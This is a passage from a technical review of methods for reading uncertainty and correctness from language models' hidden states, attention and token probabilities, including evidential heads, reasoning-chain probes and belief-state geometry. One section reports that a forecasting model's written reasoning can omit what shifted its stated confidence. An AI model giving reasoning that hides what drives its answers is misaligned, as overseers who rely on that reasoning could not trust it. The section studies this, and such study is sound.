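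A separate calibrator then adjusts the score using evidence about the steps, including token probabilities, the distance between the features of the reasoning and those of the conclusion, and verdicts on each step from an external judge, Mistral Small 24B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, rescaling the head's score without this evidence gave a calibration error of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.157. Adding the evidence lowered them to 0.011 and 0.049. The rescaled score was already close to calibrated, so most of the fall in the Brier score probably comes from new information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

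The judge is a likely source of that information, and it has to run on every new response as well as during training. The final score therefore depends partly on the judgment of a model three times the size of the one being probed. The judge also decided which conclusions counted as correct on HotpotQA, so its step verdicts and the labels may share mistakes. The reported running times of a few milliseconds per response are too short to include running the 24-billion-parameter judge.

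### Heads that output a distribution

Suppose a model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Those numbers could rest on a great deal of relevant training data or on hardly any. Evidential heads try to record the difference by outputting a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter α for each of the K options:

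total evidence: α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K

expected probability of option i: αᵢ / α₀

The parameters (6, 3, 1) and (600, 300, 100) give the same expected probabilities, but their totals are 10 and 1,000. The standard deviation of Canberra's probability is 0.15 with the first total and 0.015 with the second. The entropy of the expected probabilities, 0.898, can then be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as in the Bayesian treatment of many plausible models. With a total of 10, the parts are 0.809 and 0.089. With a total of 1,000, they are 0.897 and 0.001. If the total were trustworthy, one pass through one model would estimate this split, which normally requires many models.

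Ordinary training does not determine the total of the Dirichlet parameters, because logits with the same softmax probabilities can give different totals. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) have the same softmax probabilities. A common way to get Dirichlet parameters is to apply the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), to each logit z and add 1, which gives totals of 7.1 and 36. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small network to rescale a frozen model's logits separately for each input. The network uses the last hidden state to compute a distribution over positive multipliers. The method draws several multipliers, turns each set of rescaled logits into Dirichlet parameters, and averages the predictions. Because the multipliers are positive, the logits keep their order and the model's answer doesn't change.

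The evidential head was tested on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for RACE, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question. PR-AUC measured how well each quantity ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. A random ranking would score about 0.90 because the model answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The maximum probability scored 0.976 after the transformation, compared with 0.971 for a model with further ordinary fine-tuning. Total evidence scored 0.960. In distinguishing RACE questions from unfamiliar ones on mathematics, computer science and health, the maximum probability scored 0.968 and the epistemic part of the entropy scored 0.945. The transformation slightly improved the maximum probability's ranking of answers, but total evidence and the epistemic part of the entropy, which only an evidential head provides, did worse than the maximum probability.

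### Does total evidence measure missing knowledge?

Shen and colleagues objected in 2024 that the total of the Dirichlet parameters doesn't measure how much evidence the model has. They showed that many evidential methods minimise versions of one loss, which Chun and colleagues also use. For each training example, the loss compares the output with a target Dirichlet whose parameter is ν for the correct option and 1 for every other option. The researcher chooses ν, often around 10,000. With four options and a ν of 10,000, the parameters of every target add up to 10,003.

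In one common version of the loss, the best output for a given input is the average of its targets. More examples can change the output's proportions, but its total stays at 10,003 whether there are ten examples or ten million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate, so this total cannot measure it. Shen and colleagues concluded that such methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

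Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, responds by giving the total a target that does depend on the data. His head computes the proportions m and the total S separately from a hidden state h:

m = softmax(W·h)

S = S₀ + exp(w·h + b)

α = S·m

Here S₀ is a fixed minimum. Changing S leaves the predicted probabilities alone, which also means that ordinary next-token training gives S nothing to learn from. A standard evidential loss does affect S, but not in a useful way. With m held fixed, the loss for a correct token y is

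ψ(S) − ψ(S·m_y)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. If m_y is 0.6, the loss is 0.546 at S = 10 and 0.511 at S = 1,000, and it keeps falling slightly as S grows. Only a penalty holds S down. In Wang's experiments, the median S was 22,061 without the usual penalty and 55 with it. The penalty pulls towards a uniform Dirichlet, whose total in this case would be 54, so neither figure says much about the training data.

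Wang then counted how often each eight-character string occurred in the training text and trained S to match the counts. He used very small networks that predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* or *Emma*, and trained each network together with its head. For *Moby-Dick*, S distinguished strings that were absent from the training text from those that were present with an AUROC of 0.759, while entropy was no better than guessing, at 0.493.

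However, S did not track individual counts. Wang added eight more copies of 150 passages and retrained the networks. For strings that had occurred once, the target rose by 0.82 on a logarithmic scale, but S rose by no more than 0.016. He suggests that the head estimates how common strings of a similar form usually are. S was also worse than entropy at identifying errors, and the best mixture he found of the two gave S a weight of zero. About 56% of the errors were on strings that occurred in the training text, where the next character can be ambiguous.

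Other researchers compute the total differently. Chun and colleagues cite DAEDL, a method that accounts for how densely the training examples lie around a new input. The total then depends on nearby data, which partly answers Shen and colleagues. But Wang's results suggest that even where a head can measure how familiar an input is, familiarity is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### Predicting one layer from the one before

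A Bayesian approach can also be applied to the model's layers. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, start from the observation that linear maps approximate much of a model's intermediate processing. They fit Bayesian linear regressions that predict how each entry of the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. One set of regressions uses questions that the model answered correctly, and another uses questions it got wrong. For a new question, they calculate how probable the observed change is under each set:

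log [ p(change | previous layer, correct) / p(change | previous layer, wrong) ]

A final linear regression selects a few of these log ratios and combines them into a score. The scores below also include the maximum token probability. They are AUROCs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Maximum probability alone | With raw hidden states | With log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
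| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

The internal information helped a great deal with Qwen3, but the Bayesian regressions added at most 0.001 to the performance of a linear readout of the hidden states, less than the variation between repeated fits. The regressions model uncertainty about their own weights but not the language model's, so they don't provide the range of plausible language models needed to calculate the epistemic part of the entropy.

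### Attention without labels, and stability under perturbation

Attention weights can also help without a trained head. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. One attention head usually gave a lot of weight to the preceding token, but this weight dropped sharply when the model wrote "falcon", which was wrong. Their method, RAUQ, looks for such heads automatically. In each middle layer, it picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token and computes a confidence for each token i:

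cᵢ = λ·pᵢ + (1 − λ)·aᵢ·cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the attention weight, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose λ is 0.2, the previous token's confidence is 0.8 and the current token's probability is 0.9. An attention weight of 0.7 gives a confidence of 0.63, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.24. The method averages the negative logarithms of these values over the answer and keeps the highest average from any layer.

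In tests, RAUQ added 0.3% to running time, while methods based on repeated sampling added 425% to 820%. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that RAUQ does slightly worse than trained methods on the kind of data those methods were trained on, but much better on average on other kinds. The wrong answers to which RAUQ gave low uncertainty were mostly common misconceptions, which semantic entropy also misses.

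These results depend on more than attention. An earlier attention-only method scored 0.069 on a measure of how much answer quality improves when the most doubtful answers are withheld. Restricting it to generated tokens and selected heads raised the score to 0.144, and the full RAUQ formula, with token probabilities and the link to the previous token, scored 0.413. For instruction-tuned models, the developers set λ to 0.9, which leaves attention only a small role. They chose the value for base models using a small set of scored answers, so RAUQ needed a few labels during development. Its results are also not fully independent confirmation of those from trained heads, because the two research teams overlap.

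Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, measure how easily an answer changes. Their method, CCPS, pushes the final hidden state in directions chosen to disturb the answer, records how the output responds, and trains a small classifier on those responses to predict correctness. A simplified case shows what this can add to the logit margin. If the output matrix multiplies the hidden state directly, the shortest push that makes two answers equally likely has length

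margin / ‖u₁ − u₂‖

where u₁ and u₂ are the rows of the matrix for the two answers. With a margin of 1, the length is 0.5 if the rows are 2 apart, but 2 if they are only 0.5 apart. The same margin can therefore be fragile or stable. Across four models and three versions of MMLU, CCPS lowered calibration error by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points relative to the strongest earlier method.

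### What the extra parameters buy and cost

A more elaborate head does not always rank answers better. Yu and colleagues gave every trained method about 2 million parameters and had each one score whole responses. On HotpotQA, Azaria and Mitchell's network had an AUROC of 0.749 and the uncertainty quantification head had 0.745. The head did better on two of the other three datasets and worse on the third. It can pick out a claim within a long text, but this is probably less useful when there is only one conclusion to score.

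Extra computation is a small part of what an added head requires. Shelmanov and colleagues' head has about 10 million parameters. In their tests, it added 4.9% to generation time and used 40 MB of memory, while Azaria and Mitchell's network added 4.7% and used 4 MB. These figures exclude the step that splits a text into claims.

Labeling and tuning take more resources. Labeling one model's biographies with GPT-4o cost about $100, and, as with correctness probes, each new model needs its own labels. Finding good settings for a head took about 150 GPU hours on average. When Shelmanov and colleagues made the training data more varied by adding every topic except the one they were testing, PR-AUC rose by at most 0.02.

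Overfitting limits how large a head can usefully be. Chun and colleagues tried replacing their single multiplier with a separate one for each logit, or with a full matrix. Both versions estimated uncertainty worse than the single multiplier on OBQA, a science question-answering test, and they often reduced the model's accuracy across the experiments. In image classification, after training on a small dataset, an evidential module that used the hidden states of every layer reached 2.5% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the single multiplier.

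## Can confidence be followed through a long chain of reasoning?

ChainUQ gives a single score to the conclusion that a model reaches after several written steps. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before answering, and this working can run to thousands of tokens. A model may reach the right answer partway through, doubt it, try another method and finish with a wrong answer. A single score doesn't show whether the model could have stopped earlier, which step went wrong, or whether the working changed the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate confidence at many points in a response.

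### Wrong answers tend to be longer

Any such estimate should outperform a very simple one, the number of tokens in the response. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses from three reasoning models on four benchmarks. The median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Ranking responses by length alone, with shorter ones treated as more reliable, gave an AUROC of 0.686. Semantic entropy, which needed ten sampled answers per question, gave 0.678.

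A long chain of reasoning is evidence that the answer may be wrong, since hard problems take more working and the model is more likely to fail at them. But length also affects some scores through arithmetic alone, such as a product of token probabilities or a sum of token uncertainties. Averaging over the tokens avoids this, but a long stretch of routine text can then dilute the effect of a few uncertain tokens. To show both effects, Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4, a Google model, 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is. They kept the answer fixed and filled the reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, ..."). As the counting got longer, summed uncertainty scores rose and averaged ones fell.

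To find out what a score adds beyond response length, they divided each model's responses on each benchmark into ten groups of similar length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The AUROC for length alone dropped to 0.524, close to guessing. For TokUR, which reruns the model with small random changes to its weights and sums the resulting uncertainty over tokens, it dropped from 0.696 to 0.602. Counting tokens is easy, so these length-matched figures are a better guide to whether a more complicated readout is worth having.

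### Stopping at an intermediate answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the answers a model reaches during its reasoning are right. They started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", then merged chunks until each one held an intermediate answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and marked them against the answer key. For each answer, the probe used the last-layer hidden state at the end of the chunk. The probes could include one hidden layer, but many of those that did best in tuning were linear.

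Across six models and four datasets of mathematics and logic questions, most probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on hidden states from earlier in each chunk, before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at the end. However, about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. Accuracy is a poor measure here, partly because the training loss gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers. The AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk, and this is better evidence that the signal strengthens as the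 answer approaches.

They then used the probe to stop the reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, the Llama model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH and got 88.2% of questions right, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning, a difference of two answers on about 490 test questions. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

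Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but don't use this information efficiently. The reduction in tokens from stopping early doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that the later tokens rarely changed the outcome on these questions, but the probe had been trained on thousands of answers to similar problems, each labeled right or wrong. A model without those labels may have good reason to check its work. Testing whether the model uses the signal requires experiments that change it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which steering along a correctness probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy. The stopping test also replayed finished responses from one model on one dataset, and Gemini had already found the intermediate answers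 in them. A deployed system would have to find those answers as the model writes.

### Three ways to fail

If confidence changes during reasoning, how it changes might be more informative than its level at one point. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested this using token probabilities and their gradients rather than hidden states. At every token, they computed three measures of uncertainty for both the next token and the model's eventual answer. They summarised each of the six resulting curves by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression on these 30 numbers predicted whether the final answer was correct.

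On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 for five models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the first 300 tokens alone gave 0.801. On ProntoQA, a logic benchmark, it ranged from 0.519 to 0.799. Uncertainty fell more steeply, and less linearly, in correct responses than in wrong ones. If the slope is measured per token, response length may contribute to this signal, because the same total fall gives a gentler slope over a longer response. These differences between typical curves don't show where a particular response went wrong.

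Subhnil and colleagues looked for that point directly. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempt 35,854 hard mathematics problems, mostly four times each. They divided each response into steps of at least 400 tokens. For the wrong responses, they went back to the start, to the first two steps and then to every second step, and had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times. The share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reached the right answer estimates

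V(t) = probability of a correct answer when continuing from step t

The best value still to come is then

V*(t) = the largest V at step t or any later step

Here is an invented wrong response:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, from 8 rollouts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| V* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The response fails at step 6, the first step where V* is 0.1 or lower. The dip at step 2 doesn't count as the failure because the model recovers from it. Subhnil and colleagues call a response like this a PIT and the failing step its PIT step. If V* is already 0.1 or lower at step 0, the response is a capability gap, because the model almost never solves the problem from the start. If V* stays above 0.1 throughout, the response is a near miss, and another attempt could still succeed even from the last recorded step. For the 8B model, about 53% of wrong responses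 were capability gaps, 38% were PITs and 9% were near misses.

The researchers then trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether each final answer was right. The probe is a small transformer with about 17 million parameters that reads hidden states from two layers at every step, so it is closer to an added head than to a linear probe. On new problems it was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

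For the 8B model, the probe gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 81% of PITs, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. Some high scores for wrong answers are unsurprising, because about 83% of all responses were correct and a calibrated score will therefore often be high. But the probe was better at flagging wrong answers that another attempt might have fixed than those where the model had no realistic way back. After adjusting for response length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, the gap between PITs and near misses was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model.

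This pattern depends on the probe as well as the hidden states. A second probe read the same hidden states but learned to predict the rollout success rates of wrong responses instead of a simple "wrong" label. The confidence probe scored a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The probes also differed in other design choices, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

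### Does confidence fall at the failing step?

The confidence probe's score was only slightly lower at the PIT step. For the 8B model, it averaged 0.035 lower than at the other steps of the same response, but PIT steps tend to come late, and the difference from steps at a similar position was 0.005. For the 4B model, that position-matched difference was 0.002, with an interval that included zero. A drop this small would be of little use for finding an error.

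Subhnil and colleagues also tested three probes that predicted the location of the PIT step. The pointer probe learned the location directly from finished responses. The value probe learned to predict rollout success rates, and the final-label probe picked the step where its estimate of success dropped most. The comparison was a "length rule" that picked a step a fixed fraction of the way through the response, regardless of content. The table gives the share of predictions within two steps of the PIT step. Its results for the value and final-label probes come from the versions that read only hidden states.

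| Probe | Model | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe didn't beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes gained 2.6 percentage points in one version and 1.7 in another, but only the first gain was distinguishable from zero. The hidden states may therefore hold a little information about the location that length doesn't provide.

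Two problems make this a weak negative result. Because of an indexing error, the stored hidden states often came from earlier in the response than intended. In about half of the responses, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy because a few rollouts give only a rough success rate. A smaller set of rollouts covered 815 of the same PITs and gave a different failure type for 84 of them. A probe that reads only the text so far is also limited because V* depends on what the model writes later.

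### Directions made from words

The probes described so far needed marked answers or rollouts. Braun and colleagues instead built their readout from lists of words that express doubt and certainty. They look for the direction in a middle layer's hidden states that makes the model more likely to produce a word such as "unclear", now or later, and use it as a measure of doubt.

A simple way to do this is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer's hidden state. It ignores everything the remaining layers would do. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, approximates the effect of those layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a given layer, the lens uses the average

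J = mean of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over many ordinary texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. Here h(t) is the hidden state at the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the one at the last layer. If u is the output matrix's row for a word, scaled by the weights of the final normalisation, that word's direction at the chosen layer is

g = Jᵀu

Suppose hidden states have two entries, u is (1, 2), and J has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Then g is (4, 2). The logit lens would use (1, 2), which points in a different direction. Computing J requires running texts through the model and measuring gradients, but it doesn't require marked answers or changes to the model. Braun and colleagues used 100 Wikipedia passages to compute J for Magistral 1.1, a reasoning model from Mistral.

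They took 61 words for doubt and 348 for certainty from two published lists, and used a sentence encoder to sort them into four categories:

- ambiguity ("ambiguous", "puzzling")
- incompleteness ("unknown", "undetermined")
- conflicting evidence ("contradictory", "inconclusive")
- general uncertainty ("doubtful", "dubious")

The certainty words include "unquestionably" and "doubtless" but also "dignified" and "yep". Words that take more than one token were dropped, and the direction of each remaining word was scaled to length 1. In each category, the average direction of the certainty words was then subtracted from that of the doubt words, which removes whatever the two sets have in common. The four resulting directions were adjusted to be at right angles to one another, and together they span the U-Space.

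To check that the categories correspond to something in the model, Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one detail. One prompt describes a morning van and an evening van and then says that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, while its partner specifies the morning van. In Qwen3.5, the average difference between the hidden states of such pairs pointed towards "ambiguous", which ranked second out of 248,320 vocabulary items. But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlapped considerably, with cosines of 0.51 to 0.65, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. The right angles in U-Space are therefore imposed by the method, and the model's own distinctions are less sharp.

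### From four directions to one score

The readout, called the U-Lens, projects a hidden state onto the four directions, which gives four coordinates α₁ to α₄. It divides them by their overall length ‖α‖ and computes

s_c = ln(1 + exp(2α_c / ‖α‖)) for each category c

A = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

The logarithm makes every s positive, so leaning towards certainty in one category can't cancel out doubt in another. A is largest, at 2.63, when all four coordinates are equal and positive, and smallest, at 0.63, when they are equal and negative. It is 2.44 when the first is positive and the others are zero. Dividing by ‖α‖ discards how far the hidden state extends along these directions, so A measures the balance between doubt and certainty but not the strength of either.

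A can be computed at every token to map the reasoning, but the score for a whole response uses only its value at the marker that ends the reasoning. The U-Lens multiplies this by the average next-token entropy over the reasoning:

S = A × mean entropy

A high S means the answer is more likely to be wrong. With a mean entropy of 0.2, S can range from 0.13 to 0.53 depending on A. Braun and colleagues describe entropy as the first-order part of the score and A as the second-order part. The benchmark results can't confirm that A reflects a separate evaluation of the answer, since the hidden state at the marker could also reflect how hesitantly the model wrote. But A isn't just a count of the listed doubt words, because the U-Lens did as well on the 77% of Gemma 4 responses whose reasoning contained none of them as it did overall.

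### A small advantage over length

Braun and colleagues tested the U-Lens on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral 1.1. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (many subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) and TriviaQA (facts), with 1,000 from each. These are AUROCs averaged over models and benchmarks:

| Score | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
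| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| A alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| U-Lens (A × mean entropy) | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The U-Lens has the highest average in both columns, but it beats length, measured in tokens, by only 0.025 when all responses are included. Its results also vary more between models, with a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.014 for length. On Magistral, it scored 0.657, below both length at 0.678 and A alone at 0.685. On Gemma 4, TokUR did best.

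The evidence is stronger once length is controlled for. The U-Lens then beat the best competing method on all three models, by 0.022 on Gemma 4, 0.019 on Qwen3.5 and 0.047 on Magistral. The table also shows why the multiplication helps. Across all responses, A alone does almost as well as the full score, but its performance drops more than twice as much as the full score's when length is held fixed. Part of what A measures therefore seems to overlap with length, and entropy adds something different.

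A linear probe trained on marked answers from the same benchmark still does better than the U-Lens. The probe was fitted to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning for 256 marked responses, with another 256 used to choose its settings. It averaged 0.810 on Gemma 4, 0.792 on Qwen3.5 and 0.754 on Magistral, compared with 0.732, 0.743 and 0.657 for the U-Lens. The U-Lens is mainly attractive when nobody has marked answers for the task, although turning its score into calibrated confidence still requires some, as it does for entropy.

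The token-by-token map has been tested less. When Qwen3.5 wrote that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, the U-Lens labeled "specifies" as incompleteness, which makes sense, but it labeled the last word of the answer, "her", as general uncertainty, which is harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues also steered models along the four directions, but the benchmark results cover only the single score per response.

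### How much is settled before the reasoning starts?

For some questions, confidence may change little during the reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained to forecast news events. Each prompt contains a question and usually a handful of news passages, and the model reasons before giving an answer and a probability that it is right. In an 8-billion-parameter forecaster based on Qwen3, probes on the hidden states predicted correctness about as well at the end of the prompt (AUROC about 0.76) as late in the reasoning (0.756), and the model's stated confidence was similar (0.758). The late probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, however, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093.

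The written reasoning can also leave out what moved the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news passage at a time and compared the new responses with the originals. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of these the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. A probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107. The test compared wording rather than meaning, and some agreement is expected because the probe and the stated probability both depend on the same computation, so the paper's term for the probe, "lie detector", is too strong. Still, the result shows that someone who reads only the reasoning can miss a change in confidence.

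With a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecaster, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered at once. This method uses the model's output, not its hidden states. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 56% and 64% in two sets of questions from a different news source. Stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

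One pass can also show how the model's probability is spread over possible answers. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answers, computed the entropy of their probabilities and divided the 302 test questions into thirds:

| Spread over answers | Correct immediately | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They then trained a small classifier on this entropy and three related numbers to decide whether the model should answer a question immediately or reason first. On held-out questions, this saved 30% to 47% of tokens and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning. The confidence intervals for the accuracy difference included zero, but each set had only a few hundred questions, so a small loss could go undetected.

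This shortcut suits forecasting because much depends on what is already in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news passages mentioned the answer, but on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. In mathematics, a model often has to compute its answer step by step, so an immediate answer would probably match the final one much less often.

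## What shape does uncertainty take inside the model?

Braun and colleagues chose their four directions of doubt in advance, from lists of words. Other researchers have looked for the existing arrangement of a model's internal vectors. Uncertainty could be a position along a line, a point in a triangle of competing possibilities, or a pattern spread over many layers. The arrangement they find depends on the kind of uncertainty they study.

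### A task where the right uncertainty is known

Nobody can compute exactly how uncertain a model should be about natural text. So in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks where Bayes' rule gives the exact answer.

In their bijection task, each sequence has its own secret rule that pairs every number from 1 to 20 with a different number from 1 to 20. The model sees some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of a new input. After k − 1 pairs, 21 − k outputs remain and all are equally likely, so the correct entropy, measured in bits (with logarithms to base 2), is

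H(k) = log₂(21 − k)

The entropy of the ideal prediction is 4.32 bits before the model has seen any pairs, 3.32 bits after ten, and 1 bit when two outputs remain. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings. Training ran for 150,000 batches of 64 sequences, which covers at most 9.6 million pairings, so the model cannot succeed by memorising them. It has to learn the simple rule of excluding the outputs already seen and spreading the probability evenly over the rest.

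A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct entropy on average over 2,000 new pairings. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the model's full set of probabilities with the correct ones and found them nearly identical. A network of similar size without attention, which received the whole sequence as one long input, was off by 1.85 bits.

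They then examined the outputs of the attention heads using principal component analysis. This method finds the straight line along which a cloud of points varies most, called the first component, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. If there are only two lines, and the variance is 9 along the first and 1 along the second, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. By the end of training, the attention outputs lay along a smooth curve ordered by the correct entropy. Earlier, the points with low entropy had been bunched together. As they spread out, the model's predictions improved, mostly at late positions where few outputs remained. In a later paper, the same researchers reported that the first component accounted for 84% to 90% of the variance.

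Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, suggest how training could produce such a curve. They examine value vectors, the vectors that an attention head weights and adds up. A training step changes the value vector of token j by

Δvⱼ = −η Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention that position i gives to token j, uᵢ is the direction of change in the head's output at position i that would increase the loss fastest, and η is the step size. The positions that attend most to a token therefore have the most influence on how its value vector moves. For example, if one position attends with a weight of 0.9 and has u = (1, 0), and another attends with a weight of 0.1 and has u = (0, 1), a step size of 0.1 moves the vector by (−0.09, −0.01). Value vectors can keep specialising this way after the attention weights settle, which fits the late spreading of the curve. But the derivation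 covers only a single attention head and doesn't prove that the curve must be ordered by entropy.

It is also unclear whether the curve in the bijection task represents entropy or position in the sequence. Unless an input repeats, the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs the model has seen, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position.

A second task avoids this problem. Its sequences come from random processes with five hidden states, so the correct entropy depends on which symbols appear. A transformer matched it to within 0.0001 bits at the training length and 0.03 bits at 2.5 times that length. Results from two other kinds of network on this task show that vectors can lie close to a line that has nothing to do with uncertainty, so a large share of variance in the first component does not by itself show that the component tracks entropy. In an LSTM, an older recurrent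 design, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the final layer, but a linear readout explained only 0.4% of the variation in entropy. In Mamba, a newer design, the corresponding figures were 22% and 40%.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Entropy reduces a distribution to one number, but a model that follows a hidden process needs to keep track of the distribution itself. Suppose the process is in state A, B or C. A belief about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle, or simplex. The corners represent certainty and the centre complete ignorance.

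Suppose each state produces its own letter (a, b or c) with a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two letters with a probability of 0.1. After each letter, the process stays in the same state with a probability of 0.8 and moves to each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

| | A | B | C | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
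| After the letter "a" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| After a possible change of state | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| After the letter "b" | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 1.23 |

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear projection of the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the projected points closely reproduced the fractal. Because the fit used the correct beliefs, the result shows that a linear readout can recover the triangle, but the triangle may not be the most prominent shape in the residual stream.

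Even if a model represents its beliefs over three possibilities perfectly as points in a flat triangle, a linear probe cannot recover their entropy from that triangle. The beliefs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) all have an entropy of 0.92 bits. If a linear probe gives this value at all three points, it must also give it at their average, the centre of the triangle, where the entropy is actually 1.58 bits. A linear probe can therefore read entropy only if the model's vectors contain more than a flat map of its beliefs.

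### Looking for an entropy axis in language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for a similar entropy-ordered arrangement in models trained on natural text. With no exact posterior to compare against, they mostly used the model's own next-token entropy. For each prompt, they joined the value vectors of all the last layer's attention heads at the final token, rescaled each entry to the same variance, and computed principal components. These are the shares of variance in the first two components:

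| Model | Mixed subjects | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 20.4% | 50.2% |
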